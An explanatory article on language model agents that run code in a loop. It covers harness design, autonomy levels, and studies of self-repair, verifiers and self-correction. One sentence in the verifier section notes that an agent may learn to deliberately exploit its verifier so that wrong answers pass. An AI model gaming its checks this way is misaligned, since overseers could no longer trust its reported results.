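# Language model agents that run code and learn from the results: what they mean for measuring capability and autonomy

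## What is a tool-using language model agent?

A language model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to run some code. Ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write the next instruction. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and other people use them to search the web, make purchases or sort email. Software engineering was the main use in early 2026, making up nearly half of the actions sampled in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models.

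Acting and observing in a loop can raise an agent's success rate considerably without any change to the model. An agent's test score depends on the model, the program around it, the tools provided and the time allowed. Readers need some knowledge of these parts to judge what a score means for capability, or for how far an agent can work unattended.

### The model and its context

A large language model works on tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or a fragment of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. The model computes the probabilities using internal numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed during ordinary use, which engineers call inference.

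The context is the text the model can read at a given step. Its maximum size is called the context window. Bolin (2026) points out in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, that the window has to hold both the input and the output of a call to the model.

The model retains nothing between calls. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes it as a "stateless inference engine", so the surrounding program has to resend any earlier steps that should influence a later one. Codex resends the whole conversation with every request. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the context holds 100,000 tokens after 100 steps, but the program has sent about five million in total, because the total grows with the square of the number of steps. Providers reduce the repeated work by storing the computation for the unchanged opening part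 of the text. When that works, Bolin notes, the computation needed to run the model grows only in proportion to the length of the conversation.

### Tool calls, the sandbox and the harness

A language model by itself only produces text. A tool call is text in an agreed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. Codex's shell tool, for instance, takes a command, a working directory and a time limit. A separate program recognises the call, runs it and captures the result.

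Running commands written by a model is risky, so many systems run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files a command can change and whether it can reach the network. A sandbox may not cover every tool an agent uses. For example, Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, but external tools that a user adds have to enforce their own limits.

The harness is the program that sends the model its prompts, runs its tool calls and returns the results. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model plus a harness, where the harness is everything except the model. Product names tend to obscure this distinction. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) reports that the vendor's documentation describes Claude Code as a harness and Claude as the model inside it.

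The terms for the software around the model are not settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Some authors use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that operates during it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) reasonably drops this distinction, because the running software keeps rebuilding the scaffold. An evaluation harness is separate software that runs a complete agent on a set of test tasks.

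The survey on self-improvement represents the agent at time $t$ as a pair, $A_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the weights and $\Sigma_t$ is everything in the harness (prompts, memory, tools and control logic). A test score measures the weights and harness together.

### The loop, step by step

With the weights fixed, $\theta$ needs no time index, and the procedure is short:

1. The harness builds the first context, $c_1$, from its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's task.
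2. The model produces an action, $a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$. The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the probability distribution over possible actions that the weights assign to this particular context.
3. If the action contains no tool call, the harness treats it as the answer and stops.
4. Otherwise the harness runs the call, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as a program's output, an error message or a test result.
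5. The harness appends both to the record, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_t)$, checks its limits and goes back to step 2.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses this cycle to distinguish an agent from a workflow, in which a programmer has set the path in advance. Step 2 of the cycle involves chance, so two runs from the same starting context can diverge early and end differently. Since $\theta$ never changes, an observation can affect later behaviour only through the context or through something the agent has changed in its environment, such as a file.

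Suppose a file called `stats.py` contains a function, `mean`, that divides the sum of a list by its length. One of the function's two tests requires it to return 0.0 for an empty list, and that test fails. A run might go as follows.

| Step | Action | Observation | Source files | Context | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run the tests | One pass, one failure; the traceback ends in a division by zero in `stats.py` | Same | Gains the command and the traceback | Same |
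| 2 | Open `stats.py` | The text of the function | Same | Gains the code | Same |
| 3 | Insert a line that returns 0.0 for an empty list | Confirmation of the edit | `stats.py` changes | Gains the edit | Same |
| 4 | Rerun the tests | Two passes | Same | Gains the result | Same |
| 5 | Write a closing message, with no tool call | None; the loop ends | Same | Gains the message | Same |

The traceback is execution feedback, and it narrowed the problem to one operation on one line. The full record of the five steps is the run's trajectory. If someone deletes the context afterwards, the repaired file remains, but the model is the same as it was before step 1. If asked to fix the same mistake in another project, it would start with no record of this run.

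A run normally ends with a closing message. As Bolin observes, the message may also be a question to the user, and in either case it shows only that the agent has stopped, not that the work is right. Harnesses also limit turns, tokens, money or time, and their defaults differ widely. Among the systems that Barbaste and colleagues examined, Google's Gemini CLI stops after 100 turns unless the user changes the setting, a harness called Hermes allows 90 steps and then one last call for the model to summarise its work, and another, Pi, has no cap.

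When the context of a long run approaches the size of the window, the harness usually performs context compaction, replacing older material with a summary before continuing. In the notation above, this replaces a long $c_t$ with a short one containing the summary and, in many systems, the most recent steps word for word. Gemini CLI compacts the history once it passes half of the model's token limit, and keeps the latest 30 per cent intact. Claude Code compacts when the window is nearly full and afterwards restores up to five files. Codex can obtain a compacted history from OpenAI's servers, which includes an encrypted item that a person inspecting the run cannot read.

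Compaction loses information by design. If the summary omits an error message from early in the run, the model can no longer use it unless the agent triggers the error again or finds the message in a file.

### From ReAct to the harnesses of 2026

The notation and much of the design come from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). (The paper numbers each observation before the action that follows it, but this changes only the indexing.) Earlier work had mostly treated reasoning in words and acting in an environment as separate subjects. *ReAct* combined them in one sequence by adding a new kind of action, the "thought". A thought changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it stays in the context, where later steps can build on it. The researchers used Google's PaLM-540B with its weights frozen and showed it a few human-written worked examples.

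The early results were mixed. On FEVER, a test of checking claims against Wikipedia, ReAct reached 60.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.3 for reasoning without lookup and 58.9 for lookup without written thoughts. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several articles, ReAct scored 27.4 per cent and reasoning without lookup scored 29.4. Yao and colleagues read samples of the HotpotQA runs by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures of reasoning without lookup and none of ReAct's. Of ReAct's failures, 47 per cent were reasoning errors, which included runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions.

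Why the method helped is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) varied the prompts and traced the performance to how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. Even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the results. These findings are a serious objection to ReAct as a theory of planning, but a much weaker objection to the loop, which only needs a model that can use the results of its actions.

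Code then became the common way for agents to act. *If LLM Is the Wizard, Then Code Is the Wand* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the shift from systems with a few tools hard-coded into the inference procedure to models that write function calls or programs themselves, choosing inputs to suit each case. An environment can also run the code and report errors automatically.

By July 2026 the loop had grown into a class of large software products. Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and found variations on ReAct in all of them. They divide a harness into seven subsystems. The smallest system in the study, mini-SWE-agent, covers all seven in roughly 100 lines of code, if deliberately leaving out a subsystem counts as covering it.

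| Subsystem | Job | At the small end | At the large end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with execution and ends the run | A plain repeat loop | A stored log of events that can replay or branch a run (OpenHands) |
| Model integration | Assembles the prompt and connects to the provider | One library call and one template | Five purpose-built connections serving 29 provider profiles (Hermes) |
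| Tools | Defines and runs the available actions | A single shell tool | 43 tools, some loaded only on demand (Claude Code) |
| Memory and context | Rations the window and keeps notes between sessions | A message list that grows without limit | A second agent that maintains the notes (Codex) |
| Safety and permissions | Allows, blocks or queries actions | Limits on cost and steps | Written rules, a reviewing model and a sandbox (Codex) |
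| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | None | Agents that start agents of their own (Claude Code) |
| Extensibility | Lets users add functions | Replaceable Python components | Plugins from a marketplace (Codex) |

Most of the extra code in the big systems handles safety, user interfaces and connections to other software, but some of it affects whether a task gets done. To stop the kind of repetition seen in ReAct, Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, and OpenCode asks the user what to do after three. Claude Code and Codex have no automatic check for this. Aider, one of the older coding agents, checks the code after an edit and sends any failures back to the model, up to three times by default. Hermes can refuse a final answer if the agent has changed code without producing new evidence that it works. In such cases, part of what looks like care by the model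 comes from the harness.

The study's evidence is limited because its researchers read code without running any of the systems, and for Claude Code they relied on a source snapshot that had circulated in March 2026. They also warn that counts of tools and features go out of date within weeks, though the general anatomy has held up. They found rapid change in Codex, which grew from about 621,000 lines to 1.12 million in a single quarter. Some of its instructions now arrive from OpenAI's servers without the user installing anything. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can alter an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, so a product name and a model name are not quite enough to identify what someone tested.

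### Capability and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do under a given set-up. Autonomy is the extent to which it completes work without a person helping it, correcting it or choosing its next step. The two are easy to confuse because the most impressive demonstrations tend to show a lot of both.

Gemini CLI's settings pull them apart. In its default mode the harness asks the user to approve tool calls. A second mode lets file edits through and still asks about shell commands, and a third approves everything. The weights and the tools are the same in all three, and only the person's part changes. (A fourth mode, for planning, restricts the agent to reading, which cuts into what it can do as well.)

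Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base a scale on this idea. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without user involvement, and they rank five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They illustrate the levels with one agent and one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent provides summaries when asked. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the work and consults the user about direction. They also describe an agent that has high autonomy but can do very little, because it runs all day in the background with only a calculator.

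An agent's autonomy is only partly independent of its capability. A developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask, but removing the stops from a weak agent does not enable it to finish the job, so capability still limits how much work an agent can complete alone. Feng and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they say that capabilities may influence autonomy.

Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of the deployment, produced jointly by the model's behaviour, the user's style of oversight and the product's design. The usage data fit that view better than the view that autonomy is purely a design decision. Claude Code requires manual approval by default, yet new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work, those at the 99.9th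 percentile, also grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, with no jump when a new model came out. Running time is a rough proxy for autonomy, since a faster model finishes sooner and the mix of users was changing, but a steady rise across model releases is hard to explain by capability alone.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most existing evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Agents usually have no one to consult during a benchmark run, so the results can show which tasks an agent finishes alone, but not how often it would have asked for help, or needed it, with a user present. Even the time horizon, which expresses an agent's ability as a length of task, measures how long a human expert would need for the task, not how long the agent can run unattended.

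## Why does running code help, and when does it not?

Running code can raise an agent's success rate in three ways. It can provide a fact that the model could not have known, expose a mistake that the agent then repairs, or show which of several attempts to submit. One run can combine all three, and the success rate alone does not show how much each contributed. The three depend on different conditions, so a set-up that prevents one can still allow another.

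### Information, repair and selection

Without tools, even an excellent model can only guess at facts that are absent from its weights, such as which version of a library a particular computer has or what a company calls the columns in its customer database. *Lemur* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2023), a paper introducing open models for agents, tested such situations separately from debugging. It classes writing and fixing a function as "fully observable" because the model can see everything relevant from the start. Searching an unfamiliar computer for a hidden string, or a simulated house for an object, is "partially observable" because the agent has to act before it can know what the solution involves.

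Repair is different, because the model could in principle have got the answer right the first time. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that counts the zeros at the end of a factorial, translated from C++ to Python. Dividing two integers in C++ drops the fractional part, while Python's `/` operator keeps it, so the translation returned 1.8 where the answer was 1. Any model that writes both languages has seen this basic difference many times. The wrong output shows that it matters on this line, and the repaired version uses `//`.

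Selection doesn't require understanding the mistake. An agent can write ten programs, run them all and submit one that passes the tests. Researchers usually report the potential of this method as pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. An agent achieves that rate only if it has a verifier, meaning something that can pick out a correct attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model acting as judge.

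### How repair compounds

Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all be right, and the agent makes an error it never corrects in 1 per cent of them. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability $0.99^{100}$, about 37 per cent. Suppose next that execution feedback exposes nine in ten of these errors and that the agent fixes each one it sees. The rate of uncorrected errors drops to 0.1 per cent per step, and the task succeeds with probability $0.999^{100}$, about 90 per cent, even though the model is no more accurate when it first writes a step.

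The benefit grows with the length of the task. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes little difference on a single step, but on a long task it lets the agent take 1,000 steps instead of 100 before its chance of getting every step right falls to 37 per cent.

Real errors are not always this easy to catch. An agent that misreads the specification at step 3 may work on the wrong thing for fifty steps without a single command failing. Checking can also introduce errors. If it catches nine errors in ten but also leads the agent to spoil one correct step in every hundred, the success rate for the 100-step task falls to 33 per cent, which is lower than without checking.

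### What Self-Debugging measured

Chen, Lin and colleagues gave an early demonstration, called Self-Debugging, of a model repairing its code without any change to its weights. The model writes a program, and the harness runs it against unit tests, small checks that a given input produces the expected output. If a test fails, the model receives a feedback message and writes a new version. In the fuller variants, it first explains its code line by line or works through the execution in writing. The model had up to ten rounds, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

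The researchers used two benchmarks that came with tests. TransCoder has 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, with ten tests each, and the model saw all ten. MBPP has 500 basic Python problems with three tests each, and the model saw one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by GPT-4 and by code-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model. (OpenAI also called the older model Codex, but it is not the agent of that name.)

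| Set-up | TransCoder, code-davinci-002 | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, code-davinci-002 | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| One fresh attempt if the first is wrong | 84.5 | 80.0 | 65.4 | 77.0 |
| Repair, with only a verdict as feedback | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Repair, with the failing test shown | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Repair, with the failing test and the model's own explanation | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
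| Best repair result without running the code | 83.9 | 78.4 | 66.2 | 76.4 |

Execution made most of the difference on the translation task, where GPT-4 gained 13.1 points with it and 1.1 without it. The same feedback can help two models for different reasons. Telling GPT-4 only whether its translation was correct helped about as much as a fresh attempt, and most of its improvement came when it saw the failing test. In contrast, code-davinci-002 gained 8.9 of its 12.1 points from being told only whether its translation was correct.

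The comparison between repair and a fresh attempt is uneven. Repair could run for up to ten rounds, while the baseline got only one extra program. But on MBPP the baseline used all three tests to decide whether to try again, and repair had only one. GPT-3.5, which the table leaves out, did slightly worse on MBPP with repair from the failing test (72.2 per cent) than with a fresh attempt (72.6). An experiment has to give both methods the same amount of computation to show whether repair is worth what it uses.

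### Repair or a fresh attempt?

Let $p$ be the chance that a first attempt succeeds and $r$ the chance that a repair fixes a failed one. An attempt followed by one repair then succeeds with probability $p+(1-p)r$. With $p=0.3$ and $r=0.45$, this is 0.615. If the repair takes as much compute as one attempt, the same compute allows two independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.7^2=0.51$, so repair is better. If the repair takes as much compute as two attempts, because the model has to read the failed program, the error message and its own diagnosis, the same compute allows three independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is then $1-0.7^3=0.657$, so independent attempts are better.

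In general, a repair that costs as much as $c$ attempts is worth making when

$$r > 1-(1-p)^c.$$

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with generating more programs independently. A model wrote several programs for a problem. If none passed the tests, the model received the error message for each one, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a repaired version. The researchers counted both original and repaired programs, and compared the result with that from the same total number of independent programs. To reduce computation, they generated one large collection of programs and repairs per problem, with 50 first programs in each, and simulated runs with fewer programs by sampling from it 1,000 times.

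When GPT-4 attempted 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises ranging from introductory to competition level, starting with many different programs worked better than making many repairs to a few, presumably because at least one was more likely to be nearly right. Ten initial programs with one repair each achieved 1.05 times the success rate of 20 independent programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each achieved 0.97 times the rate of 22 independent programs. Even the best configuration beat independent attempts by only 8 per cent. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on APPS as a whole, but gained up to 34 per cent on the competition-level problems, where its success rate without repair was low.

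Comparing methods by the number of programs they generate slightly favors repair, because the explanations use tokens too. Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis counting tokens instead and found the same overall trends. Repair looked somewhat less useful when the model generated programs one at a time, as it does for a person using a chat assistant.

The gains are small partly because $p$ and $r$ tend to rise and fall together. GPT-4 repaired 28.8 per cent of its failures on introductory problems and 8.6 per cent on competition problems. Problems where a repair is likely to work are often ones where a fresh attempt would also have worked.

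The other reason is poor diagnosis. The researchers took 40 failing programs by GPT-4, mostly for easier problems, and asked 16 people with programming experience to explain the faults. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6 per cent of the time when it worked from these explanations and 33.3 per cent when it worked from its own. Of GPT-4's 80 explanations, 32 were plainly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. Some participants said they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did. The participants had seen two of GPT-4's explanations before writing theirs, and the researchers did not record how long they took, so the experiment shows how much a good diagnosis helps but not whether human help is economical.

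These models are from 2023, so the exact multipliers should not be applied to current agents. The problems were also short, which matters more. On a puzzle that takes thirty lines of code, starting again takes about as much work as a repair. In a long software task, an agent that has worked for an hour may need to change only one line, so $c$ is far below 1. With $p=0.3$ and a repair that takes a tenth as much work as a new attempt, the rule favours repair once $r$ exceeds about 4 per cent. That probably explains why coding agents routinely repair their code even though repair helped so little in the experiment. The advantage shrinks when the agent's context is very long, because every further step has to process it again.

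An average value of $p$ can also be misleading. Suppose each attempt has a 0.6 probability of success on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is still 0.3, but three independent attempts now solve 47 per cent of the tasks, compared with 66 per cent if $p$ were 0.3 for every task. Even unlimited attempts would solve no more than half of the tasks. To solve the rest, the agent needs something the first attempts lacked, such as a fact from the environment or a better diagnosis.

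### The verifier sets the ceiling

Olausson and colleagues allowed their models to use the full set of tests that decided the score, so a program that passed was correct by definition. Outside a benchmark, the verifier makes mistakes. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also accepts a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones. Out of all attempts, a share $p$ is correct and accepted, and a share $f(1-p)$ is wrong and accepted. The chance that an accepted answer is right is therefore

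$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

With $p=0.2$ and $f=0.05$ this comes to 0.20/0.24, or 83 per cent. The formula does not depend on the number of attempts, so more attempts raise the chance that the verifier accepts something but do not make the accepted answer more reliable. The table shows the results when the agent keeps trying, up to a limit, and submits the first answer that the verifier accepts.

| Attempts allowed | At least one would be correct (pass@k) | The agent submits a correct answer |
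|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% |
| 10 | 89% | 78% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 83% |

The ceiling is lower on hard tasks. With the same verifier and $p=0.02$, only 29 per cent of accepted answers are right. A developer would most want to allow many attempts on hard tasks, but a verifier that accepts a small share of wrong answers also does the most harm there.

If the verifier accepts only a fraction $t$ of correct answers, $tp$ replaces $p$ in both places in the formula. When the agent is choosing among independent attempts, a wrongly rejected answer mainly means that the agent has to make another attempt. In a repair loop, however, the agent goes on to change a program that already worked.

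The discussion above covers only accidental errors by the verifier. An agent may also learn to exploit the verifier deliberately, which can make $f$ much larger than the developer measured in testing.

### Tests that the model writes itself

When a task comes without tests, an agent can write its own. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used this approach for programming tasks, as part of a method meant to let agents learn from failure without changing the weights. After each trial, an evaluator scores the result. The model then writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and the harness adds it to the context for the next trial. The harness keeps only the last one to three reflections so that the context does not overflow.

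The method worked well in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores through text commands. Over 12 trials the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks, and Shinn and colleagues reported an improvement of 22 percentage points over ReAct alone. In one example the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It carried the mug to the wrong desk and failed when it tried to use the lamp. It noted in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1, and on the second trial it went straight there. Much of this gain comes from information carried from one trial to the next rather than from better reasoning.

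For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and revised its code until the code passed them or the trials ran out. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, GPT-4's success rate rose from 80 to 91 per cent, but on MBPP it fell from 80 to 77. The results differed because the model's tests were less reliable on MBPP. Among programs that passed the tests, 1.4 per cent were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16.3 per cent on MBPP. (These percentages are one minus the value of the formula above, not $f$ itself.) GPT-4 was right about 80 per cent of the time on MBPP before any testing, so passing the tests raised the probability of a correct program only to about 84 per cent. Failing them was even less informative, because 59 per cent of the MBPP programs that failed were correct.

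A further experiment removed the parts of Reflexion one at a time, using the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. The model alone solved 60 per cent of them, and the full method solved 68 per cent. With tests but no written reflection, the agent still solved 60 per cent. With reflection but no tests, it solved 52 per cent, because it could not tell when to stop and kept editing programs that already worked. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so the ordering is suggestive at best. Reflexion also did not improve results on WebShop, a simulated online shop, or on HumanEval with a weak open model called starchat-beta.

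Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* that Reflexion used hidden tests to decide when to attempt a repair. Shinn and colleagues describe Reflexion as relying on the model's own tests. The MBPP result gives their description some support, because a loop that revised only programs known to be wrong should not finish below its starting point, apart from chance differences between runs.

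Chen, Tao and colleagues asked four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, to write ten tests for each problem, then checked the tests against reference solutions. On HumanEval, 85 to 90 per cent of the tests had the right expected output. However, a single wrong test is enough to reject a correct program, and only 44 to 59 per cent of the test suites across HumanEval and MBPP had no wrong tests. The models were good at thinking of inputs to try but worse at working out the right outputs, which is the same problem they had to solve to write the program.

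The consequences varied with the difficulty of the problems. The next table shows the terms of the formula, calculated from the researchers' results for GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

| Difficulty | First programs that were correct ($p$) | Correct programs accepted ($t$) | Wrong programs accepted ($f$) | Accepted programs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
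| Easy | 89% | 37% | 18% | 95% |
| Medium | 33% | 15% | 3% | 69% |
| Hard | 6% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

On the easy problems, GPT-4o's tests rejected nearly two-thirds of its correct programs. On the hard ones, they accepted only 3 per cent of the wrong programs, but every program they accepted was wrong. A low false acceptance rate offers little protection when hardly any of the programs are correct.

The results of repairing programs with such tests fit this pattern. GPT-4o's success rate on medium problems rose from 33.1 to 40.0 per cent after two rounds in which it was told only whether its program had passed, because most of the programs its tests rejected at that level were wrong. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter grading, its success rate fell from 87.8 to 86.6 per cent. Showing the model the details of the failed tests often made the results worse, because the details included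 a wrong expected answer. After two rounds of detailed feedback, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 89.0 to 79.3 per cent on HumanEval+.

The researchers also tried running the code on the model's own test inputs and showing the model the values of the variables at each stage. This feedback left out the expected outputs and any verdict, so everything in it was true. Results improved in most cases, by up to 2.6 points, and all four models did a little better on LiveCodeBench as a whole, but Llama 3 lost 1.6 points on MBPP+. Accurate information without a verdict appears safer than a verdict that is often wrong, although it helped only a little on these benchmarks.

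### Correction with no outside feedback

An agent can also review its answer without running anything. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking models to answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5 per cent correct to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.9 to 74.7, and the open model Llama 2 fell from 62.0 to 36.5.

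The researchers then repeated the exercise with oracle feedback, in which the evaluator truthfully told the model whether each answer was correct. The loop stopped as soon as the model had the right answer. GPT-4's score rose to 97.5 per cent and GPT-3.5's to 84.3 per cent. Much of the earlier enthusiasm for self-correction came from experiments like this, in which the model could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer is wrong also eliminates an option, so even a model that guessed would improve with each round.

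A little bookkeeping shows why review without feedback can backfire. If the model fixes a fraction $r$ of its wrong answers and spoils a fraction $b$ of its right ones, its new success rate is

$$p(1-b)+(1-p)r.$$

When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to look for problems in its answers to 200 questions, its score fell from 191 correct answers to 178, so it must have spoiled at least 13 of them. A model that is already right 95.5 per cent of the time can gain at most 4.5 points, and spoiling one correct answer in twenty would outweigh even that gain. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the models' inability to reliably judge whether their reasoning was correct, and add that the request to look for problems may itself have pushed them away from a good answer.

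Two more of their experiments show how easily self-correction can appear to work. In the first, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated a problem before answering. Debate with nine responses in total scored 83.0 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 76.7 for a single response and 88.2 for a majority vote among nine independent responses, so the gain over a single response doesn't show that criticism helped. The second experiment used a writing task on which an earlier study had reported a large gain from self-correction. That study's first prompt had left out some of the instructions that later appeared in its request for feedback. When Huang and colleagues added them to the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 without self-correction and 75.1 with it.

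The title of their paper is stronger than the evidence supports. In experiments by Chen, Lin and colleagues, self-correction sometimes succeeded without running the code. When translating questions into database queries, a task without tests, code-davinci-002 improved from 77.5 to 80.8 per cent by explaining each query and comparing it with the question. GPT-4 gained 3.6 points on MBPP. Developers have since trained models to check their own work, but reviewing answers still helps only if a model fixes more of them than it spoils.

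### When seeing a failure makes it more likely

The loop relies on the assumption that a model which has just seen a call fail will try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this in August 2026 on six small open models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. In the notation introduced earlier, let $c$ be the context before a failed call $a$, and let $o$ be the error message. Gumaan defines the corrective gain of the feedback as

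$$G=\log \pi_\theta(a\mid c)-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid c,a,o).$$

$G$ is positive if the model learns from the failure to avoid the call. In a simulated office with twelve tools, $G$ was negative for all six models, averaging −17.38 nats (units of natural logarithm) when the change is summed over all the tokens of a call. The average per token was −1.03 nats, which makes each token of the failed call about 2.8 times as probable as before.

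When Gumaan compared just four possible calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Under greedy decoding, where software always picks the most probable token, the models produced the failed call token for token in 19 per cent of cases after the failure and in none before it. That average comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models, which repeated the call in 43, 41 and 27 per cent of cases. The other three models repeated it in 3, 0 and 0 per cent.

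To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the tool had recorded the call, and 83 per cent of the effect remained. The models were mostly copying text already in their context, as language models are known to do, and being told that the call had failed was not enough to counteract this. Neither longer, more helpful error messages nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of a repeat.

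In a second test, three of the models had to repair Python programs using the interpreter's actual output. The tracebacks made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but the copying effect was far larger, so the net effect was still to make repetition more likely.

Changing the text helped. When the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of the failure, about three-quarters of the effect disappeared. Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, work freely on 24 tasks.

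| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error message, as usual | 42% | 31% |
| Added an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
| Blocked the model from writing the same call again | 42% | 8% |
| Deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% |

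Deleting the failure led to the most repetition, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake, and greedy decoding then produced the same mistake again. A new attempt will differ from the last only if there is some randomness in the choice of tokens or some change in the context. Blocking repeats broke the loops but didn't lead to more solved tasks, because the model had other weaknesses, such as writing a sentence where the harness expected a tool call. The instruction produced the highest success rate, for reasons Gumaan could not identify, but 24 tasks are too few to support firm conclusions.

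We don't know how far this applies to the large models behind commercial agents. The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. A line fitted through all six models has the effect reaching zero at about 38 billion weights, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan rightly declines to treat it as a prediction. The study also used artificial mistakes, made by altering correct calls so that every model faced the same ones.

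Harder tasks provide some indirect evidence. *Why Retrying Fails* (Zhanfu Yang, 2026), which Gumaan cites, fits a statistical model to results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. In the fitted model, the error rate is 7.1 times as high when the context still contains a failed attempt, and treating retries as independent overstates pass@3 by 17.4 points. Some of this could arise because tasks where the first attempt fails are harder than average. Either way, the formula for independent attempts overestimates the success of retries within a single run.

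## How does the loop differ from retraining the weights?

The loop changes only the context, which grows to $c_{t+1}=(c_t,a_t,o_t)$ after each tool call. Training changes the weights, $\theta$. It starts from a loss $L(\theta)$, a number that measures how badly the model does on a set of examples. It then works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight (the gradient, $\nabla L$) and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

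$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\nabla L(\theta).$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move, and a training run repeats it many thousands of times.

The loop and retraining can both make the same action more likely. An agent that has just read a traceback from `stats.py` will probably guard against empty lists in that file, whereas a model trained on many such repairs will probably do so in any file, without needing a traceback.

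| | Context update | Weight update |
|---|---|---|
| Where the information is | In the text of the current run | Spread across the weights |
| How long it lasts | Until the harness drops or summarises it | Until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| How much it can hold | One context window | A fixed number of bits, shared with everything learned earlier |
| Tasks affected | The current run | Potentially every task, for everyone using those weights |
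| Cost | Small, but it recurs each time the model reads the text | Large at the start, with no extra text to read later |
| How to undo it | Delete the text | Restore an earlier copy of the weights |
| Who can do it | Any user | Someone who has the weights, or a customer of a fine-tuning service |

### Capacity, cost and reversal

A model's weights have far more room for information than its context. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a context of 200,000 tokens holds at most 3.4 million bits. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each occupies 128 billion bits, nearly 40,000 times as many. However, that space already contains everything the model has learned. Chlon and Huang (2026) point out in *When Thoughts Become Memory* that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset) adds no space. The new data has to share the existing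 space with the old, whereas each context starts empty.

Chlon and Huang measure both methods by how many bits they save when the model predicts new data from the same source. For either method, the expected saving is

$$I(Q;Z)+K-D.$$

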